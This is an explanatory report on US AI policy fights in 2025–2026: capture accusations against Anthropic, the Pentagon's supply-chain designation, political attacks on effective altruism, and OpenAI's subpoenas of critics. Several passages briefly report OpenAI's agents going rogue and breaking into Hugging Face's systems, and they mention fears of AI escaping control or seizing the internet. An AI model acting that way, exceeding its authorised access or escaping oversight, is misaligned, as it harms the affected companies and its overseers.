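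Another benefit is precedent, since SB 53 became the model for New York's amended RAISE Act and a starting point for the FRONTIER Act. In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for the federal government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. In August Sacks mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that the queue for testing would slow down every American company, let China win and end in "pure regulatory capture".

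This is a much stronger argument against licensing than against SB 53. Compulsory approval before release is the kind of control over entry that Stigler had in mind. In the drug industry, for example, the trials required for approval cost so much that small biotechnology firms often sell their discoveries to large ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while its newcomers struggle. Much depends on which companies need approval. If the rule covers only the most capable models, the leading companies, including Anthropic, would be the first to wait.

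Anthropic's principles and commercial interests are hard to separate on chip exports. It wants strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hurt Nvidia, a supplier it depends on, but would also hold back the Chinese laboratories whose free models compete with Claude. In July 2026 Sacks objected to the related charge that Chinese companies had built those models by stealing American intellectual property. He said that calling the models tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Amodei says that Chinese firms copying Claude's abilities are not a major commercial threat and that his concern is national security. Whatever its motive, Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in restricting these competitors.

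### The same test for the industry and for Sacks

The investors behind Leading the Future want a national framework that overrides state AI laws, and there is no reason to doubt that they believe in it. Andreessen has argued for years that slowing AI leads to deaths, and Sacks has been consistent in his views on competition and China.

The moratorium's supporters have done far more to push for it than Anthropic did to push for SB 53. They paid for a super PAC network, and Sacks worked for the moratorium from inside the White House.

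Who benefits from blocking a state AI law depends on the law. Small businesses would gain from blocking one like Colorado's, but blocking SB 53 would mainly relieve Meta, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal duties to replace the state laws, so for frontier models it fits Carpenter and Moss's "corrosive" capture at least as closely as SB 53 fits the classic kind. Later versions of the framework are harder to classify because they contain real federal rules.

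Sacks also had money at stake. The New York Times reported on 30 November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. The government had granted him waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some of his holdings.

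The reporting established that Sacks had a conflict of interest but did not show that he made any decision for profit. His critics have about the same quality of evidence against him as he had against Anthropic. In both cases there is a financial interest and a policy that fits it, but no proof of motive. However, Sacks held public office, where the law treats a conflict of interest as a problem in itself.

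### The Pentagon dispute

Jones's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025) describes Amodei's trip to Washington in December 2025 to meet officials and senators of both parties, but the repair did not last. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it had demanded the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the company gave up every restriction except two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control.

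On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

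Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, including unlawful retaliation for protected speech. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* records two facts that weighed against the government and don't fit a belief that the company was a saboteur: Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation, and the government had since discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.

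The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the statute depends on what the company does, and Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to keep contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its claim that the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

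The dispute is some evidence against Sacks's accusation. Anthropic accepted a heavy loss to keep two restrictions that no regulation required, which a company concerned only with profit probably would not have done. A firm that had captured its regulators could also expect friendly treatment, but the administration was hostile to Anthropic and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. None of this shows what Anthropic wanted from SB 53, which it had endorsed before the break, but it helps explain the bill the company wrote next.

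### The call for a slower pace and the leaked bill

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace development of its most advanced models. He warned that unchecked AI could seize control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Trump dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, which carries an AFP report. Even so, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on superintelligence at the end of that month.

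On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could halt one on its own authority. Developers would have to accept independent evaluations but could pay the evaluators themselves. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

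That was in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that, without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". Ketan Ramakrishnan, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. To him, the bill read as though Anthropic's business interests had won.

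These critics, including Calvin, whose group had sponsored SB 53, came from the side that Sacks had accused of scheming with Anthropic. Their complaint was the opposite of his claim that Anthropic wanted heavy regulation to hold back its competitors. The draft offered fairly light regulation, written by a company that it would regulate, and included the override of state laws that the rest of the industry had wanted since 2025. This is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and it is the best evidence that Anthropic has tried to shape rules in its own favour.

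Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, took a more sympathetic view. He thought the bill "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading laboratories had proposed, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He pointed out that the main powers it left out were those a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse. After the events of February and June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to check the executive branch's power over it. But a safeguard against political abuse would also protect any other developer whose model the government had sound reasons to stop.

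Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that federal law should override state law narrowly, and only in exchange for a strong national standard. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that left the states unconstrained. Anthropic then agreed to revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Cimino promised clearer language to let states set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. On 30 November Amodei published another set of policy suggestions, which Deutscher covered in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026).

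## Why did effective altruism become a political target?

David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic was partly about effective altruism (EA), the movement whose donors had funded much of the AI safety field and had also invested in the company. By September 2026 the Defense Department was attacking EA by name, and a memo against it was circulating in the White House. The critics are right that a few donors support a large part of AI safety work and that several of them have ties to Anthropic, but they have not shown that those donors ran a coordinated campaign.

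### From Bankman-Fried to Ted Cruz

Effective altruism first attracted political reporters in 2022 because of Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make money he could give away. That October, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that he planned to donate as much as $1 billion by the end of December.

Bankman-Fried was the main donor to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent about $24 million in the 2022 Democratic primaries with the stated aim of preventing pandemics. At least $7 million of it supported Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who had worked on AI governance at Oxford. Flynn lost. FTX collapsed that November, and prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had paid for political donations with his customers' money. EA's opponents have brought him up ever since.

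In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many of them came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped the Biden administration with its executive order on AI. Many of the critics in these reports wanted more regulation, but feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased or intrusive AI systems and that the resulting rules would favour the largest companies.

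The first call for official action came from the right, when Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland in November 2024 about foreign influence on American AI policy. Cruz questioned why the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that began at Oxford, had not registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, company or organisation to register with the Justice Department. Cruz had some basis for asking, since a foreign non-profit can count as a foreign principal. But the law exempts genuine academic and scientific work, and much of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. Garland left office two months later, and there is no public sign that the department acted on the letter.

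### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the change of name

Sacks took up the theme after joining the White House. In the spring of 2025 he was talking about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", according to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a hostile commentary on the forum LessWrong. In October his colleague Sriram Krishnan used a similar phrase about supporters of California's SB 53.

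The label that stuck was "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Sacks used on X in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) summarises his argument that EA billionaires had used "propaganda money" to produce Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies media coverage of technology. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their funding to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

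Sacks cited a poll as proof that the money had changed opinion. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. Both figures appear in an Ipsos survey that also found shares of 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Neither of those countries was the main target of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map, so an American propaganda campaign isn't needed to explain the American figure.

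Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, also objected to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears that the billionaires pay to study. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2025. By September 2026 a Politico poll had found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But in the months before, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and the heads of the leading laboratories had called for a slower pace. Those events probably frightened people more than a decade of grants had.

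Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a week after Sacks's post. The foundation said it changed its name because it had begun to direct money for donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and because people confused the old name with those of other organisations, including OpenAI. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year could hardly have chosen and prepared a new name in a week, so the post can't have been the cause, though earlier attacks may have made a new name more attractive. The new name would have been useless as a disguise, because journalists and critics routinely give both names, but the timing made it easy to suspect that the foundation was hiding from its critics.

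### The Pentagon's posts and the memo

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought EA into official statements. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, he accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of EA to force the military into submission. *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, published in the pro-Trump newsletter The Dossier, explained the charge by arguing that people who believe they can calculate the right moral answer will come to think they may overrule the government. But the restrictions Anthropic defended on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons don't depend on EA. Civil liberties groups unconnected to the movement have argued for similar limits for years.

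The broader attack followed a week of warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down. Two days later an X account belonging to the Defense Department's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who holds that job, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump said the same day that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

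*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 17 September 2026) described an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. That month Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a large supplier to the Pentagon, compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in remarks carried by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. He argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims the right to restrain everyone else for their own good.

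The following week, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy of the memo and reported on 24 September that it was circulating in the White House. They attributed it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work there. It was closer to a campaign brief written by an outsider and read by officials than to an official document, though an AFP report in November called it "a White House memo".

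The memo's author claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". A section called "The Anthropic knot" covered the Amodeis' connections to the movement. The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried and listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of those three to Dario Amodei.

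Some of this is true. Amodei once shared a home with his future brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Amodei was also an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. But he did not found the movement, and there is little evidence that he ran any part of it.

The line about foreigners describes a real choice that EA donors openly defend. They send money abroad because a dollar saves more lives where malaria is common. The line about shrimp is a caricature. Some EA donors do pay for equipment that stuns farmed shrimp before slaughter, reasoning that hundreds of billions die each year and that sparing each one some pain costs very little. But this does not mean they value a shrimp over a child, and the movement spends far more on children's health.

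Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) makes a more serious version of the moral objection. It argues that people properly owe more to their own children and neighbours than to strangers, and that EA treats this preference as a defect to overcome. Philosophers were debating this long before EA existed. Most effective altruists answer that they accept special duties to family and only want the money people do give away to go where it helps most. Resolving this disagreement would not settle the debate over AI, since a person can put family and country first and still think that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger both.

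Effective altruism was a convenient political target. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, 75 per cent were white, 69 per cent were male, and their average age was 32. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. By then many Republicans also wanted AI rules, and calling such rules an EA project gave them a reason to keep away without anyone having to argue about the risks of AI.

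### How much rests on a few donors

The critics have a stronger case than the memo does. Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion includes technical research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure spending on public persuasion. But no other source of money came close to EA donors in the field's first decade, and she describes Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest of them. A single grant can determine whether a group exists at its present size. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

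A donor in that position can influence groups without giving orders, because groups that depend on one funder have reason to choose projects it will like and to avoid criticising it in public. The funder also decides which questions get researched at all. A legislator may then hear the same view from a think tank, a university centre and a campaign group, and mistake it for three independent opinions when it partly reflects one funder's choices.

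People inside the movement have described its influence in similar terms. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His possible examples included export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and the safety policies of AI companies. He was arguing for patient work over publicity, but a critic could quote him as admitting that the movement exerts its influence out of public view.

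The fellows are weaker evidence of control. They number about a dozen, some of them outside government, while Congress has well over 10,000 staff. Similar placements go back to at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began putting scientists in government offices. But the fellows matter more than their number suggests, because few congressional offices in 2023 had anyone who understood machine learning. When an office has only one such person, that person may well write the first draft of a bill.

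The financial ties to Anthropic matter more. Bankman-Fried's companies made one of the early EA investments in Anthropic, a stake of about $500 million that FTX's bankruptcy managers have since sold to repay creditors. But many of Anthropic's employees and other early investors have links to EA, and the company is preparing to list on the stock market. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that newly rich AI workers will give through a small group of EA-aligned organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Stan reported a projection of $40 billion a year in new money, which depends on two AI companies' listings. The figure is speculative, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the field has ever had. Groups that are meant to judge AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies' shares for funding, which would give them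 a financial reason to hope the price stays high. Safety advocates who distrust Anthropic have as much reason to worry about this as Sacks does.

### What the Stanford Review found

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, tried to show that the donors and the people they fund had acted together. It claimed "evidence of a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Its account covers events from July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, to Amodei's essay on 12 September.

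| What the Review documents | What it infers or implies | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic ranks first or second among their donors. | Anthropic's friends in Congress moved on cue. | Obernolte had published a draft of his bill in June, before the break-in. Leading the Future also supported him. |
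| Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise a July letter in which 1,300 laboratory employees asked for a slower pace. Both have EA ties. | The EA network produced the protest. | The groups' support was public, and the signers worked for competing companies. |
| The researchers from Redwood and METR, another evaluation group, who investigated the break-in have EA backgrounds and funders. | Their report prepared the ground for Amodei's essay. | OpenAI published its own report on the incident the same day. |
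| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. | Coxon's resignation was a planned media campaign. | This inference is sound as far as it goes. |

The Review's account is not always reliable. It says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark is its president. It links Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to Bankman-Fried because Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from an FTX fund. But by the Review's own dates, Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.

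It also calls Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist" and uses him to connect Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement. Crawford is best known for promoting technological progress and has written about how his views differ from those of EA's longtermists. Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, which explains his interest in the subject better than a link to Crawford does.

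Companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so donor rankings that put Anthropic first mostly reflect gifts from its employees and any company PAC. Such gifts may still win a politician's attention, but they do not show that the company asked for a particular bill.

The evidence about Coxon is the strongest. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so the people who shared his post within minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, probably knew it was coming. The Review was right to call a resignation timed with a newspaper and sympathetic allies a planned publicity effort, though whistleblowers and campaigners of every kind do this.

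Much of the rest of the Review's evidence is association, such as accounts on EA's online forum, former flatmates, a marriage and past romances. The Review cites no message, document or witness in which anyone discusses a common plan. The triggering event, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happened without any help from EA donors. People who know one another and have feared rogue AI for ten years would respond quickly and in similar ways when an AI system went rogue, even without a plan.

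The same method would also incriminate the Review, because its former editors include Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's named backers. These ties don't show that the industry ordered the article.

The industry's publicly traceable political money comes from even fewer donors. One investment firm and one married couple gave nearly all the money in Leading the Future's main fund, and Meta funded its own super PACs. The comparison is imperfect, because the industry's donors paid for election work while effective altruism's donors paid for a whole research field. After January 2025, the industry was better placed to influence policy from inside government. Sacks and Krishnan, both from venture capital, made AI policy in the White House, whereas a fellow in a Senate office is a junior employee.

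### The replies

Open Philanthropy answered Sacks mildly. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supported non-partisan work on both. Adelstein argued that rich people's agreement with a warning is not evidence against it. He is right, but the source of the money still gives outsiders a reason to check the research more carefully.

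Leaders of EA organisations say their critics mistake one cause for the whole movement. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". He gave no figures there, but the claim is plausible, since GiveWell alone directs several hundred million dollars a year to health and poverty charities. It may not stay true if shares in AI companies become the movement's main source of wealth. Robinson also said that attendance was recovering after the damage from FTX and that people were "curious to learn about us now". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who leads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

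Daniela Amodei rejects the label, as her brother does. "I don't identify with that terminology," she told Wired in 2025. Many effective altruists dropped the name after Bankman-Fried's fall, according to Pirate Wires. The denials persuade few critics, since the marriage, the friendships and the early investments remain. But the label is a poor guide to what someone thinks, because many people with no link to EA share its fears about AI, and some effective altruists work at the companies that other members want to slow down.

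Critics on the left attacked EA before the Trump administration did. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2022 that money given in the name of safety had helped to build the powerful systems it was supposed to guard against. Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI is the obvious example. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls EA an "obscure pseudo-philosophy" that tries to turn complex goals into equations. It is equally critical of accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and treats both movements as cover for the technology industry's usual ambitions. Sacks thinks EA holds AI companies back, while these critics think it gave them money and an air of virtue. Both could be partly right, since the same donors funded AI labs and groups that wanted to restrain them.

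Weiss-Blatt has since shifted her attention from the movement's funding to its policies. In October 2026, in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she accused the movement of turning thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Strict limits on dangerous AI would indeed require someone to monitor large computing projects, and people can judge that drawback without knowing who funded the proposal.

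### Has the government investigated?

Cruz's letter asked for an inquiry into EA's funders, but no federal agency or congressional committee had publicly opened one by early December 2026.

On 22 September 2026, two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups in the AI debate. Their letter concerned opponents of data centres and a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman, rather than EA groups. The chairmen said the network had moved $278 million into American advocacy, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). An attack on EA's charities could look similar. The chairmen asked whether donor-advised funds, which let a donor give through an intermediary, had hidden the source of the money, and Moolenaar said that violators should lose their tax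 exemption.

The new Congress is unlikely to investigate EA. Democrats gain control of both chambers, including the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. The late-November plans collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Google, Nvidia's chip exports and the technology companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security. However, the IRS still answers to Trump, and it could begin an audit without the public knowing because the law keeps its audits of particular charities confidential. The publicly known legal demands for safety groups' records came from OpenAI.

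## Why did OpenAI subpoena non-profit groups that criticised it?

OpenAI began subpoenaing documents from its non-profit critics in August 2025. The company said it wanted to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, or another competitor was funding them. The groups said the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating them. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, but it also asked for records that had little or nothing to do with him. These included one group's communications about California's SB 53 while the legislature was still debating the bill.

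### How Musk's lawsuit made the subpoenas possible

In an American civil case, each side can collect evidence from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Each side can also send outsiders a third-party subpoena, which orders them to hand over documents or testify. A lawyer in the case can sign the subpoena on the court's behalf without a judge's approval, and someone delivers it, usually by hand.

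The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the work of finding them must be proportionate to their value. A recipient who thinks the demand goes too far can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and the sender then gets nothing more unless a judge orders disclosure. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but ignoring it risks a penalty for contempt of court. A broad subpoena is therefore cheap to send, while resisting one safely requires a lawyer.

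Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose as a non-profit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the company's conversion to a for-profit during the case, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She offered an early trial instead, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign to harm it through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets. The bid, made that February, was for $97.4 billion. OpenAI later said that Musk had tried to bring Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, into the bid, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). That explains why several of the subpoenas mention Meta.

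If Musk had secretly paid non-profits to attack OpenAI, records of the payments could have been evidence for the counterclaims. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and now opposes its restructuring, is one of the subpoenas' sharpest critics. Yet he wrote in a thread included in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* that the company had a right to such evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well-founded.

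### Who received them

OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits by mid-October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names seven, and Page described what OpenAI had asked of four of them.

| Group | What it had done | What OpenAI asked for besides links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
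| Encode | filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion; co-sponsored SB 53 | all its funders; everything on SB 53 and on OpenAI's structure |
| The Midas Project | co-published a critical 50-page report, The OpenAI Files; organised an open letter | all its funders; everything on OpenAI's structure and possible investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | took part in a public letter against the restructuring | all its funders; everything on OpenAI's structure, SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have barred the conversion |
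| Ekō | ran a petition to protect OpenAI's non-profit mission | all its funders; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| San Francisco Foundation | asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | dealings with Meta and Zuckerberg; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | criticised the restructuring | similarly broad requests, according to its director |
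| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | campaigned against the conversion | probably much the same |

Several of these are not AI safety groups. The San Francisco Foundation is a local charitable foundation, and Ekō campaigns against large companies on many subjects. All seven, however, opposed the restructuring, under which OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. Such a company can raise money from investors more easily but must consider a public purpose. The critics feared that the non-profit would lose control of the company and much of its wealth.

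### Nathan Calvin and Encode

OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with a subpoena as Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

He said little about the details until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. "I didn't want it to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting," he told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. On 10 October he accused OpenAI, in a long thread on X, of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to Musk.

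Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day by publishing the list of nine requests. Five concerned Encode's dealings with Musk, and two of those also covered its dealings with Meta and FLI. The five requests covered any part Musk played in founding the group, any coordination or communication with it, any gifts, and any involvement in an open letter to OpenAI. Another request concerned Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

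The remaining three had no such limit. OpenAI asked for the name of every funder and the amount and date of each gift, every document Encode held about OpenAI's governance, and every document and communication "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Calvin said these requests covered his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Because SB 53 protects whistleblowers, some people may have talked to Encode about the bill in confidence. If Calvin had complied in full, OpenAI could have learned which of its current and former employees had spoken to a group lobbying for the law, and what they had said.

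Encode objected in writing and handed over no documents. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been civil in their exchanges, and that Encode had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He also said the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, which conflicts with Calvin's account of being surprised. Kwon was repeating what the company's outside law firm had told him, and neither man has published a record of the call.

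### Tyler Johnston and The Midas Project

On the evening of 19 August, Tyler Johnston's roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, to deliver them. Johnston was travelling in California, so the two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for his organisation, eventually reached him by email.

OpenAI asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's governance, changes to that governance, and possible investments by for-profit companies. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. The OpenAI Files had relied partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and Johnston also had private information about the more than 10,000 signers of the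 open letter.

He wrote on X that he would have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". He told Field that the organisation's tax return was public and showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. A lawyer advised him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and he did not hand over the full set of documents.

Johnston said he later tried to buy legal insurance and that every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, adding that this was another way of limiting speech.

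### OpenAI's explanation and a dissent from inside

Kwon argued that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He wrote that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect subpoenas, and that these were routine and were not an accusation of wrongdoing. He applied the argument to The Midas Project and other groups because they had publicly campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

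He also denied that the company had targeted SB 53. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then narrow the request in negotiations, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only commented on how to fit it with other standards. But OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin thought that could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important parts of the law.

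The Decoder quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying that the goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether the funders held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed on X, where he wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He was writing in a personal capacity and at what he called a possible risk to his career. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" and that OpenAI should take part in debates on AI law, but thought it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

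Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's use of agreements that discouraged departing employees from criticising the company by putting their shares at risk. He recalled that the company recognised and corrected that mistake after a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke out. Kwon offered no similar correction for the subpoenas.

### Evidence-gathering or intimidation?

The strongest point against OpenAI is the breadth of its requests. Kwon is right that lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. That can explain why OpenAI's lawyers requested "all documents" about Musk, but not why they chose SB 53 as a subject. They could have asked only for communications with Musk about the bill, but they asked for everything on SB 53 and mentioned Musk's involvement as one example. The request for documents on OpenAI's governance is also hard to justify, because the company has its own governance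 records.

OpenAI has a better case for wanting the full list of funders, because Musk could have given through an intermediary and a list of only his own gifts might have missed it. But Kwon and O'Leary both said they were interested in competitors generally, while the counterclaims accuse only Musk and his company xAI. A donation from an Anthropic shareholder, for example, might have interested OpenAI but would not have been evidence against Musk.

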